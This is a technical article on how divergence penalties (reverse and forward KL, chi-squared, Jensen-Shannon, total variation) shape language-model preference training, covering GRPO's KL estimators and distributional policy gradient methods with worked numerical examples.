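The forward-KL row can serve as a check. With β = 0.1, λ is about 1.0595. The multipliers are 0.1/0.0595 = 1.68 for the good answers, 0.1/0.5595 = 0.179 for the mediocre one and 0.1/1.0595 = 0.094 for the harmful one. Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.840, 0.084, 0.071 and 0.0047, which sum to one up to rounding.

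The good answers have nearly the same probabilities in all four cases, but the remaining 8% is split differently between the mediocre answer and the harmful one. Forward KL gives the harmful answer about four times as much probability as reverse KL does, and gives the mediocre answer slightly less. The squared Hellinger distance gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.0033, which is between the values for Jensen-Shannon and forward KL. The mixture of chi-squared and KL that Huang, Zhan and colleagues use would give it about 0.0003.

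With a total variation penalty, the model keeps the base model's behavior if β is above 1. If β is between 0.5 and 1, the harmful answer disappears and the average reward is 0.80. If β is below 0.5, the mediocre answer disappears too and the average reward is 1. An average reward of 0.96 is therefore possible only at exactly β = 0.5, and only by an arbitrary choice.

The divergences appear to differ much more when compared at the same β. At β = 0.1, the harmful answer keeps a probability of 0.000004 under reverse KL and 0.0047 under forward KL, which is more than a thousand times as high. But the two models no longer earn the same average reward (0.998 under reverse KL and 0.960 under forward KL), so most of the gap reflects the strength of the penalty at that β and not its shape. Chi-squared at β = 0.1 removes the mediocre answer as well as the harmful one and reaches an average reward of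 1. An experiment that swaps one divergence for another without retuning β therefore changes both the shape and the strength of the penalty.

The difference in shape remains after retuning, though. Reducing the harmful answer's probability to one in a million takes a β of about 0.088 under reverse KL and about 0.00002 under forward KL. That probability shrinks exponentially as β falls under reverse KL, but only in proportion to β under forward KL.

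### Covering the base model means covering its faults

Zhang and Ba give another explanation of why forward KL is lenient toward bad answers. They show that changing the penalty has the same effect on the optimum as keeping reverse KL and reshaping the reward. A forward-KL penalty with reward r has the same optimum as a reverse-KL penalty with reward −β·log(λ − r), plus a constant. They prove that this reshaped reward preserves the ranking of responses but is convex in r, so it widens differences among high rewards relative to differences among low ones.

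In the four-answer example, the mediocre answer's original reward is 0.5 below that of the good answers, and the harmful answer's is another 0.5 lower. In the reshaped rewards at β = 0.1, these gaps shrink to 0.224 and 0.064. Using forward KL thus amounts to using reverse KL with rewards that rate the harmful answer only slightly below the mediocre one.

For any penalty that never cuts a response's probability to zero, reverse KL with a suitably reshaped reward can produce the same optimum. Developers can't use one fixed reshaping for every prompt, because λ depends on the rewards and base probabilities of all the responses to a prompt. The equivalence also holds only at the optimum, so training can follow different paths under the two objectives.

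*SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in RLVR, similarly argues that forward KL encourages coverage indiscriminately and can leave probability on responses that earn no reward. The example supports this, since the penalty does not distinguish low-reward behaviors worth keeping from those that are not.

The probability left on harmful answers can matter over many samples. If users sampled 1,000 answers from each model with an average reward of 0.96, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be about 69% under reverse KL and 99% under forward KL. It would be zero under chi-squared if the model matched its target exactly.

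Forward KL's leniency toward low-reward responses is useful when the reward is wrong. A checker may reject a correct proof because of its format, or a reward model may give a low score to an unusual but good essay. Under forward KL, no response can fall below β/(β + R) times its base probability, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards for the prompt. At β = 0.1 and R = 1, that floor is one eleventh, so the misjudged proof would still appear occasionally. A chi-squared penalty could reduce its probability to zero. The right penalty therefore depends partly on whether low rewards more often reflect real faults or scoring mistakes.

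### How far a rare response can rise

Forward KL's floor keeps existing behaviors from disappearing, but it doesn't make the penalty cautious overall. Scoring a faulty response too high can have a much larger effect than scoring a good response too low.

Suppose that one response has a base probability of one in a million and that a flaw in the reward model gives it a reward of 1, while every other response gets 0. With the values of β from the four-answer table, the flawed response would have these probabilities at the optimum:

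- 0.0004% under chi-squared
- 0.007% under reverse KL
- 90% under forward KL
- 93% under Jensen-Shannon

The forward-KL result follows from the multiplier, β/(λ − r). Every other response has a reward 1 below the best, so its multiplier is less than β/1, or 0.1. All the other responses together can therefore keep at most a tenth of the probability, and the flawed response gets the rest, however rare it was. With a reward gap of G, its share is at least 1 − β/G. The penalty itself would do little to prevent this, but training would have to sample the flawed response first, which may never happen if the model produces it once in a million attempts.

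The penalty for adding probability to rare responses depends on f at large u, the opposite end from the one that governs removal. There, the slope f′(u) multiplied by β gives the extra penalty for each further unit of probability on a response that the base model hardly ever gives. Go and colleagues list the limits of this slope as infinity for reverse KL, log 2 for Jensen-Shannon, ½ for total variation and zero for forward KL. Under forward KL, adding probability to a rare response therefore carries almost no penalty in itself, and nearly all the penalty comes from taking that probability away from common responses.

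GX-Chen and colleagues warn that the target under a forward-KL penalty may not be mass-covering, as this case illustrates. Every base behavior keeps about a tenth of its former probability, but nine in ten answers are the same.

Chi-squared is the most resistant of these penalties to errors in the learned reward. Its multiplier cannot exceed 1 + R/(2β), whereas reverse KL's can be as large as exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are 6 and about 22,000. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove similar bounds for their mixture of chi-squared and KL: as 1/β increases, the upper bound grows linearly and the lower bound shrinks exponentially. They argue that KL is too weak to prevent overoptimization, in which a model's reward keeps rising while its real quality falls. Chi-squared most heavily penalizes moving probability to responses that the base model rarely produces, where a learned reward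 is least reliable.

Wu and colleagues reach a compatible result by measuring how sensitive the optimum is to errors in the estimated reward. If λ is held fixed and the reward of one response is off by 0.01β, reverse KL changes that response's multiplier u by about 1%, whatever its size. Under forward KL, the multiplier changes by u%, so a response that has risen tenfold moves by 10%. Under chi-squared, it changes by 1/(2u)%, so the responses that have risen most are the least sensitive. The bounds that Wu and colleagues prove on how quickly their algorithms learn depend on the largest such sensitivity. These bounds are tighter for a mixture of chi-squared and KL than for reverse KL, and looser for forward KL.

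They also ran simulations with ten actions and linear rewards, in which the mixture left a smaller gap to the optimum than reverse KL did. They define this gap relative to each penalty's own objective, so the result is evidence that the mixture's optimum is easier to learn, not that it is a better model.

### The rare good answer stays rare

In the four-answer example, the rare good answer starts out a tenth as likely as the common one and remains so under reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared penalties. Its probability rises from 0.05 to about 0.084, but the common answer's probability rises by the same factor. This happens whenever f is strictly convex, because the multiplier then depends only on the reward, and the two answers have the same reward. The previous section showed the same result for correct answers under reverse KL.

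Lowering β doesn't help either. To make the two good answers equally likely, developers have to give the rare one a higher reward, as GX-Chen and colleagues propose, or use a different base model. Under reverse KL the required bonus is β·ln 10, about 0.54 at the β in the table.

Total variation is the exception. When training with this penalty removes the harmful answer, the objective is the same however the freed 5% is split between the two good answers, because both have the top reward. Giving all of it to the rare answer would double that answer's probability and make the two more balanced, but giving all of it to the common answer would score equally well.

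Exact ties are common in RLVR, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1, but learned reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score. Even a small difference in score can greatly change their relative probabilities. If the rare good answer scored 0.05 lower than the common one, reverse KL would multiply the common-to-rare probability ratio by 1.65 at β = 0.1 and by 148 at β = 0.01.

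Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version of this for KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties. They group responses into strategies, which are sets of solutions that training tends to reinforce together, and measure the gap in effective reward between the best strategy and the second best. For any level below 100%, the best strategy's share exceeds that level once the ratio of this gap to the penalty strength β is large enough. They conclude that a penalty of fixed strength cannot always prevent the model from concentrating almost entirely on one strategy.

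The threshold depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose the best strategy has 10% of the base model's probability and all others have equal, lower rewards. To raise the best strategy's probability to 99%, the reward gap must be about 6.8β under reverse KL and about 90β under forward KL. With β = 0.001, which some training runs use, those gaps are 0.007 and 0.09, so either penalty would do little to stop ordinary reward differences from concentrating the model on the best strategy. If two strategies tie for the best reward, the theorem doesn't apply, and their probabilities keep the same ratio as in the base model.

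### What a penalty limits

Every f-divergence penalty limits how far preference training can take a model from its base, in the sense that a larger β always keeps the optimum at least as close to the base model by that divergence's own measure. But the penalties differ greatly in how they limit changes in the frequency of particular behaviors, which are the changes users notice. The table gives the range of possible multipliers at the optimum, with figures for R = 1 and β = 0.1.

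| Penalty | Lowest possible multiplier | Highest possible multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp(−R/β), or about 1/22,000 | exp(R/β), or about 22,000 |
| Forward KL | β/(β + R), or 1/11 | No fixed limit |
| Jensen-Shannon | About ½·exp(−R/β), or 1/44,000 | No fixed limit |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 1 + R/(2β), or 6 |
| Total variation | 0 | No fixed limit |

Under a penalty that sets no fixed limit on growth, even a very rare response can dominate if its reward is high enough relative to β. Only chi-squared and reverse KL restrict how much a rare behavior can grow, and only forward KL strongly protects a behavior that scores badly.

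When β is small, reverse KL's limits are so wide that they hardly restrict training. At β = 0.1, a behavior that the base model shows once in a billion responses could rise to about one in 45,000. At β = 0.01, the upper limit on the increase is a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so the same behavior could become almost certain. A developer who relies on the penalty to keep dangerous behaviors rare therefore needs to know the reward range and β, because a KL term doesn't by itself show that the model is safe.

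Every strictly convex penalty preserves the base model's ratios between equally rewarded answers at the optimum, whatever the value of β. If half of the base model's answers at a given reward level cite a source, half of the answers at that level still do at the optimum. Changing the divergence only changes how probability is divided among reward levels. Preference training can therefore make a trait more or less common at the optimum only if the reward favors or disfavors the trait itself or something it tends to accompany. A harmful habit that raters fail to notice can remain as common as it was in the base model, and it will become more common if it happens to appear more often in highly rated answers.

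## What the KL term in training code penalizes

The targets in the previous section apply when training follows the gradient of the chosen penalty. But training code estimates the penalty from sampled responses, and an accurate estimate can have the wrong gradient. The best-known case is the KL term in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. The term's value estimates reverse KL, but its average gradient is that of forward KL.

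### Three estimators of reverse KL

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different responses of 1,000 tokens, so no computer can sum the KL over all of them. Developers instead average an estimate over responses that the fine-tuned model generates. For a sampled response y, let ρ = π₀(y)/π(y), its probability under the base model divided by its current probability. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that much later work relies on, compared three estimators:

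- k1 = −log ρ
- k2 = ½(log ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Reverse KL is defined as the average of k1 over the model's own samples, so k1 is right on average. But single values can be negative and vary widely, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that even the estimate from a whole batch can be negative. k2 is never negative and varies less, but its average differs slightly from the reverse KL.

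k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1. Over the model's own samples, the average of ρ is Σ π·(π₀/π) = Σ π₀ = 1, so the added term averages zero and k3 remains right on average. It is also never negative, and the addition cancels much of the noise. For two bell curves with a KL of 0.005, Schulman found that the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k3. With a KL of 0.5, the figures were 2 and 1.7, and k2 was off by 25%.

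### Subtracting an estimate from the reward or differentiating it

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, written ∇, which is the direction in parameter space in which the penalty rises fastest. The model affects the average of an estimator k in two ways, because it determines both the value of k for each response and how often each response appears. The gradient therefore has two parts:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k·∇log π]

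Here ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes response y more likely.

Early RLHF systems subtracted β·k1 from each response's reward and treated that penalty as a constant, which gives only the second part. GRPO instead adds β·k3 to the loss and differentiates it with the sampled responses held fixed, which gives only the first part.

The gradient of k1 averages to zero over the model's own samples. The base model does not change during training, so ∇k1 = ∇log π, and the average of ∇log π is Σ π·∇log π = Σ ∇π, the gradient of a sum that always equals one. Using k1 as a loss therefore adds noise but no penalty. Subtracting k1 from the reward instead adds k1·∇log π to the loss gradient. On average, this term is the exact reverse-KL gradient, because the only other part of that gradient is the average of ∇k1, which is zero.

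k2 behaves well as a loss despite its biased value. Differentiating it gives −log ρ·∇log π, which is k1·∇log π, the same gradient that k1 gives in the reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, recommend these two configurations for that reason.

The gradient of k3 as a loss takes three steps.

1. Since ρ = π₀/π, the gradient of ρ is −ρ·∇log π and that of −log ρ is ∇log π. Adding them gives ∇k3 = (1 − ρ)·∇log π.
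2. Averaged over the model's own samples, the 1 contributes nothing, as with k1. The rest is −Σ π·(π₀/π)·∇log π, or −Σ π₀·∇log π.
3. Forward KL is Σ π₀·log π₀ − Σ π₀·log π. Only the second sum depends on the model in training, so the gradient of forward KL is also −Σ π₀·∇log π.

Tang and Munos (2025) derive this result in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* and point out that the penalty is accidental. All of the loss's pull toward the base model comes from the term ρ − 1, which Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant c keeps the estimate of reverse KL correct on average but multiplies the gradient of the loss by c.

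Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B. The base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved them to 0.9 and 0.1. Reverse KL is then 0.37 and forward KL is 0.51. As A's log-odds increase, reverse KL rises at a rate of 0.20 per unit and forward KL at 0.40. In the last two columns of the table, a positive gradient means the term pulls the model back toward the base model, and a negative one means it pushes the model further away.

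| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average value | Average gradient as a loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.20 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

k3 in the reward works backwards here. Its value is high for B because training has made B rare, so subtracting it from the reward makes B rarer still. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, derive the general form, which is the reverse-KL gradient minus a forward-KL gradient. Using k3 in both places cancels the forward-KL part and leaves the correct reverse-KL gradient, 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

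### What the difference does to training

Close to the base model, the direction of the KL hardly matters. Schulman notes that for small changes, all f-divergences with a smooth f have the same shape up to a constant factor, and this factor is the same for both KLs. Further away, the gradient of k3 used as a loss differs from that of reverse KL. If a response has become 100 times as likely as under the base model, the correct multiplier on ∇log π is 4.6, but k3's is 0.99 and can never exceed 1. If the response has become 100 times less likely, the correct multiplier is −4.6 and k3's is −99. Liu and colleagues describe k3 as a first-order approximation to the correct penalty, too weak when a response has become much more likely and far too strong when it has become much less likely. This agrees with the forward-KL result, since both describe the same gradient.

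Using k3 as a loss also changes where training ends up. In Tang and Munos's simulations with 100 possible responses, training with this loss approached the forward-KL optimum and did not reach the reverse-KL optimum. In the four-answer example at β = 0.1, reaching the forward-KL optimum would make the harmful answer more than a thousand times as common as the developer intended.

### Where the forward-KL result stops holding

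The derivation describes an average, and a training run may be far too short to reach it. Suppose a response has a base probability of 0.1 and training has cut it to one in a million. Forward KL pulls strongly toward restoring the response, but with k3 almost all of that pull comes from the rare samples that contain it, each with a multiplier of about −100,000. It would take about 690,000 samples to have an even chance of drawing the response at least once. Until then, the term does almost nothing to restore it, so a GRPO-style loss lacks much of the protection offered by forward KL estimated from the base model's samples.

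The samples must also come from the current model. GRPO usually takes several training steps on each batch, so after the first step the samples come from an older version of the model, π_old. The PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that when tokens don't come from the current model, k3 is still a nonnegative measure of difference but no longer estimates forward or reverse KL.

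Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, trace this mismatch in GRPO to a missing weight, w = π/π_old. Multiplying k3 by w corrects for samples drawn from the older policy. It also fixes the KL direction if the software differentiates the whole product, because the derivative of w supplies the missing part of the gradient, even at the first step, when w equals 1. Zhang and Ba give k3 the correct reverse-KL gradient in the same way, using a factor whose value is 1 but whose gradient is not zero. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives corrected losses for both directions.

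The KL over whole responses is the expected sum of the KLs at each token, given the text so far (the prefix). For forward KL, the prefixes come from the base model. GRPO instead applies k3 to each token after prefixes that the fine-tuned model wrote, so its average gradient is a sum of forward-KL gradients for the next token, not the gradient of forward KL over whole responses.

Suppose the base model begins half of its proofs with the words "by induction" and the fine-tuned model almost never does. The per-token penalty still applies at the start of the proof, but it rarely applies to anything after those words, so the fine-tuned model could get worse at finishing such proofs with little added penalty. Tang and Munos conclude that the per-token k3 loss does not give even part of the gradient of any standard divergence over whole responses.

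Correcting the direction at each token does not fully solve this problem. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a per-token loss leaves out how an early token changes the KL at later ones. The correct gradient for a token depends on the sum of the log ratios log(π/π₀) from that token to the end of the response. Using k2 as a loss is therefore equivalent to using k1 in the reward when the code treats a whole response as one choice, as Liu and colleagues do in their proof, but not when it adds up a separate k2 for each token.

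Putting k1 in the reward covers the later tokens but causes another problem in GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses to a prompt. If the reward already includes the penalty, this division changes the balance between the task reward and the penalty from prompt to prompt. Yao and colleagues therefore add the summed log ratios after GRPO has normalized the rewards. They report higher pass@16 in their main large-model experiments, with less drift from the base model than with the usual KL losses.

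### Experiments with different estimators

Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3 in both positions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. They used β values between 0.05 and 1 and drew fresh samples at every step.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
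| k1 as a loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus per-token forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 as a loss | Per-token forward KL | Stable |

Of the two stable configurations, putting k1 in the reward gave the more accurate models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, accuracy was on average 6% higher in relative terms on two mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences. Qwen models trained with k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat those trained with k3 in the loss alone.

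Shah and colleagues credit the correct gradient, but other differences could contribute. They compared the configurations at equal β, but the same β can produce penalties of different strength in the two directions. Accuracy generally fell as β rose, so a configuration could look better just because it restrains the model less. The k1 penalty also differs from the k3 loss in accounting for later tokens. The comparison is therefore good evidence for choosing k1 in the reward over GRPO's default, but weak evidence that reverse KL is a better penalty than forward KL.

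Some of their measurements fit the derivation. With k3 as a loss, forward KL from the base model stayed lower than with k1 in the reward, and entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, stayed higher. However, when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at β = 0.5, they found slightly lower entropy with k3 than with k2. k3 also kept the model less close to the base model. The two experiments used different models, penalty strengths and reverse-KL methods, and together they don't establish that GRPO's accidental forward KL keeps outputs more varied.

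The results for k1 as a loss also differ. Liu and colleagues found that training with it produced curves nearly indistinguishable from those of a run with no penalty, as the theory predicts. Shah and colleagues saw instability, which they tentatively attribute to the added noise.

Tang and Munos tested whether the direction of the KL matters more when the two models are far apart. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001. Using k3 as a loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and reverse KL as using the correct per-token gradient. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, which was much further from it at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced reverse KL, while k3 reduced it only a little. Gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it fastest.

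Zhang and colleagues report accuracy up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, on problems from the American mathematics competition AIME. Besides correcting the KL term, their method changes how the algorithm limits large updates, and it penalizes distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original base model. The gain therefore cannot be attributed to the correction alone.

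### Which training recipes still use the penalty

Most RLHF training keeps a KL penalty, as Lambert reports, but recipes for reasoning models vary. DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 model that made GRPO widely known, was trained with k3 as a loss. According to Shah and colleagues, DAPO dropped the term the same year to let the model explore further and save the memory used by a copy of the base model.

Several other recipes from 2025 also set β to zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO, gives the reliability of rule-based checkers as the reason. Mistral's developers removed the KL penalty when training their Magistral models because the models moved far from the base anyway, and they judged that the penalty was not worth running a second model. The Allen Institute for AI left the penalty out of OLMo 3 and reported no overoptimization or instability as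 a result. Shah and colleagues add that Prime-RL, a library for large training runs, appears to have removed its KL loss altogether.

Shah and colleagues' own results support this choice only in part. When every sample came from the current model, Qwen3-4B did best on a code-reasoning task without a penalty. But large training runs often generate samples while the model is being updated, so the samples come from a version several updates old. When they trained the same model this way on an arithmetic game, runs without a penalty became unstable. Adding either k1 to the reward or k3 as a loss, with a β of only 0.005, stabilized them.

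Some developers keep the penalty but periodically reset its reference model to the current model. Liu and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs that combines such resets with k2 as a loss. Resets weaken the anchor to the original model. If every stage reached its reverse-KL optimum, each would multiply a response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). After n stages, the model's distribution would be proportional to π₀·exp(n·r/β), which is also the optimum for a single run with a penalty coefficient of β/n. Ten stages at β = 0.1 would thus allow as much change as one run at β = 0.01.

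DeepSeek kept a KL term in DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, but corrected it with the weight w = π/π_old. Like Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek objects in its technical report that the original k3 gives enormous weight to tokens that are much less likely than they were under the base model. DeepSeek also varied the penalty's strength by subject and found that a weak penalty or none could work better in mathematics.

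## Controlled generation from an explicit target distribution

When developers combine a reward with a penalty, the target distribution is a by-product of the objective, and a coding choice can change it by accident. Researchers at Naver Labs Europe developed an alternative in which the developer specifies the target first and then trains the model to match it. Because they could hold the target fixed and change only the fitting divergence, their experiments isolate its effect better than most, although the models were small.

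### Constraints on single texts and on averages

Khalifa and colleagues' distributional control method selects the distribution with the lowest KL(p‖π₀) among the distributions that meet the developer's constraints. A theorem by Csiszár and Shields guarantees that exactly one distribution has this lowest value, provided that the constraints do not contradict each other.

If a constraint applies to every text, let b(y) be 1 for texts that satisfy it and 0 for the rest. The target is then

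p(y) ∝ π₀(y)·b(y),

where ∝ means "proportional to". This is the base model with the offending texts removed, which is also the distribution that the RLVR target approaches as β goes to zero.

If the constraints apply to averages, the target is

p(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(y)),

where φᵢ(y) is the value of feature i, such as 1 if the text mentions a woman and 0 if not, and λᵢ is its weight. A developer can also mix the two kinds of constraint. Requiring a feature in every text may take an infinite weight, which Khalifa and colleagues approximate with a large finite one.

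Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes RLHF as a special case of fitting a model to a target distribution and calls the general approach strictly broader. But with a suitable reward, RLHF can also reach targets defined by averages, as the second section showed. When β is positive, the only targets it cannot reach are those that assign exactly zero probability to some outputs.

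### Balancing gender in generated biographies

Khalifa and colleagues tested constraints on averages with the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which has 117 million parameters. They first trained it on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. A rule that counts pronouns classified only 7.4% of the biographies the model then generated as being about women, and they set the constraint at 50%.

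With a single yes-or-no feature, the weight λ is the log of the ratio of the target odds to the base model's odds. The base model's odds of writing about a woman are 0.074/0.926, or about 0.08, and the target odds are 1, so exp(λ) is about 12.5 and λ is about 2.5. Each biography of a woman is 6.8 times as likely under the target as under the base model, and every other biography is 0.54 times as likely.

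The proportions within each of those groups stay the same. If women made up 2% of the scientists in the base model's biographies, they would make up about 20% under the target. A developer who wants balance within a profession has to specify it, so Khalifa and colleagues also ran experiments that required a single profession and an even gender split.

| Experiment | Feature | Requested | Before | After |
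|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions | Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Scientists, half of them women | Science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| Athletes, half of them women | Sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| | Women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |

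(The paper's main text gives 35.6% for the first result.) Every share moved in the right direction, but those meant to rise a lot ended well below their targets. Part of the shortfall may come from how the method finds the weights.

### Finding the weights

With several features, changing one weight affects the averages of the others, so Khalifa and colleagues search for the weights numerically:

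1. Sample 20,000 texts from the base model.
2. Give each text an importance weight of exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(y)), which is proportional to how much more common it is under the target than under the base model.
3. Compute the weighted average of each feature, which estimates its average under the target.
4. Adjust the λs by gradient descent until these averages are close to the requested ones.

The same samples can be reused for every trial value of λ, so the search requires no further text generation. However, some of the samples must contain the feature. If a feature appears in one in 100,000 of the base model's texts, 20,000 samples will probably include no example, and no choice of λ can then raise the estimated average.

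Khalifa and colleagues stopped the search once the summed squared error fell below 0.01. With one constraint, this allows an error of up to 10 percentage points, so the target in the gender experiment may have contained only 40% women. A model that reached 36.7% would then have been close to its training target. The tolerance cannot explain the whole shortfall in science, where the result was 20 points below the requested share.

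*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) includes a softer version of this approach. It replaces the exact constraint with a squared penalty on the gap between the actual and desired feature averages, and adds a KL term toward a reference model. The optimum has the same exponential form, but each feature's weight is proportional to its remaining gap. With a single feature, the average therefore stops short of the desired value unless the reference model already meets it.

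### Why the target can be scored but not sampled

Let P(y) be the unnormalized target, either π₀(y)·b(y) or π₀(y)·exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(y)). Computing P(y) for a finished text requires only the text's features and its probability under the base model. The ratio of P for two texts is how many times more likely one is than the other under the target. Dividing P(y) by Z, the sum of P over all texts, gives the exact probability of y.

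However, a language model generates text one token at a time, while the features describe complete texts. Choosing the first word of a biography with the right probability requires knowing how often each possible word leads to a biography of a woman. Calculating this means summing over all continuations, and P provides no shortcut for doing so.

Rejection sampling avoids the problem by generating complete drafts from the base model and discarding some of them. In the gender example, a program could keep every biography of a woman and a random 8% of the rest. This would produce exact samples from the target, each requiring about seven drafts on average. Rare features require far more drafts. The word "Wikileaks" appears in about eight of every million GPT-2 texts, so a filter for it would need about 125,000 drafts for each text it kept. Training a model to imitate the target takes less computation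 in the long run.

### Distributional Policy Gradient

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, introduced Distributional Policy Gradient (DPG), a training algorithm for such targets. They warned against using P(y) itself as the reward, because the model with the highest average reward would always produce the highest-scoring text. When Khalifa and colleagues tried this with a constraint that texts be very positive, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!"

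DPG minimizes forward KL to the target instead. Its gradient follows in three steps.

1. Only log π depends on the model in training, so ∇KL(p‖π) = −Σ p(y)·∇log π(y). This is the gradient of ordinary supervised training on samples from p, which are not available.
2. Sample from some other distribution q and correct for the difference: ∇KL(p‖π) = −E_q[(p(y)/q(y))·∇log π(y)]. A text that q produces at a tenth of its target rate counts ten times.
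3. Replace p by P/Z. Since Z is the same for every text, it only changes the size of the training steps.

The distribution q can be the current model, but Parshakova and colleagues found that training then had difficulty converging, probably because q changed at every step. They instead replaced q with the current model only when that model had become better than q. Khalifa and colleagues decided when to do this by estimating whether q or the current model had the lower forward KL to the target. In their tests, updating q sped up training, especially for rare words.

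When q is the current model, the ratio P/π takes the place of a reward in the formula. Korbak and colleagues, in their paper on distribution matching, stress that DPG does not maximize this ratio. Its average over the model's own samples is Z for every model that can produce all the target's texts, so there is nothing to maximize. But they borrowed a noise-reducing technique from reinforcement learning, which subtracts the average, Z, from each ratio. Training then makes texts that break a constraint less likely, whereas without the subtraction those texts have no effect on training. In a test that required the word "amazing", with batches of 256 texts, the share of texts containing it reached 50% after a million samples with the subtraction, but never without it.

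Khalifa and colleagues compared DPG with training on a KL-penalized reward, using 17 constraints that applied to every text. Models trained on the penalized reward satisfied the constraints slightly more often on average, but their outputs were less varied. On the "very positive" task, two sentences made up 80% of the samples. When the reward is 0 or 1, the target distribution of the penalized objective keeps all qualifying texts in their original proportions, so this repetition means training did not reach that distribution.

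DPG did not reach its targets either. In one experiment in *disco*, Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) trained GPT-2 to always include "amazing", using the same total number of samples with different batch sizes. Small batches looked adequate judging only by how often the word appeared, but the models were very far from the target. With the largest batches, 57% of the texts contained the word and the forward KL to the target was 1.47. Omitting the word 43% of the time accounts for −ln 0.57, or 0.56, of this KL. The remaining 0.91 comes from wrong proportions among the texts that do contain it. Filtering the trained model's outputs and keeping about 10% of them produced the word every time and cut the KL to 0.08. The trained model is therefore also useful as a better source of proposals for rejection sampling.

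Khalifa and colleagues tested whether DPG caused such gaps. They generated a million texts with GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and used ordinary supervised training to fine-tune the model on most of the 4,600 that contained "amazing". The loss on held-out texts was lowest when 56% of outputs contained the word, and raising the share further led to memorization. They suggest that such constraints are hard to enforce without moving far from the base model, but the limit may instead come from the small number of training texts.

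### Extending the method to any f-divergence

Go and colleagues extended DPG to the whole f-divergence family and called the result f-DPG. For a fixed target p, the divergence is D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(y)·f(π(y)/p(y)). Differentiating each term gives p·f′(π/p)·(∇π/p), in which p cancels. Since ∇π = π·∇log π, the sum becomes an average over the model's own samples:

∇D_f(π‖p) = E_π[f′(π(y)/p(y))·∇log π(y)].

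Reducing the divergence therefore takes the same kind of update as reinforcement learning with a reward of −f′(π/p). Go and colleagues call this a pseudo-reward because it changes whenever the model does. In each round, the algorithm samples texts from the model, compares their probabilities under the model and the target, and raises the probability of texts with high pseudo-rewards. This method is DPG when the divergence is forward KL, and standard RLHF when the divergence is reverse KL and the target is π₀·exp(r/β)/Z.

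Each pseudo-reward in the table includes a constant that makes it zero when the model matches the target. For total variation, it is zero only at an exact match. Adding a constant does not change the average gradient.

| Fitting divergence | Pseudo-reward | Model's probability 100 times too low | Model's probability 100 times too high | Text impossible under the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | 99 | −0.99 | −1 |
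| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | 4.6 | −4.6 | −∞ |
| Total variation | ½ if π is too low, −½ if too high | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(½(1 + p/π)) | 3.9 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

Forward KL gives a large bonus to texts that the model produces too rarely and only a mild penalty to those it produces too often. The k3 loss in GRPO has the same asymmetry, since its gradient has the same form with the base model as p. Reverse KL treats the two errors symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, so its penalty has no limit. A text that the model produces a billion times too often gets a pseudo-reward of about −21, which pushes the model away from texts that are very unlikely under the target.

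The pseudo-reward for total variation does not depend on the size of the error, which makes it robust to extreme ratios. But it also does not shrink as the model approaches the target, so the updates remain noisy there. Jensen-Shannon resembles reverse KL for texts the model produces too rarely and forward KL for texts it produces too often, without giving extreme values in either case.

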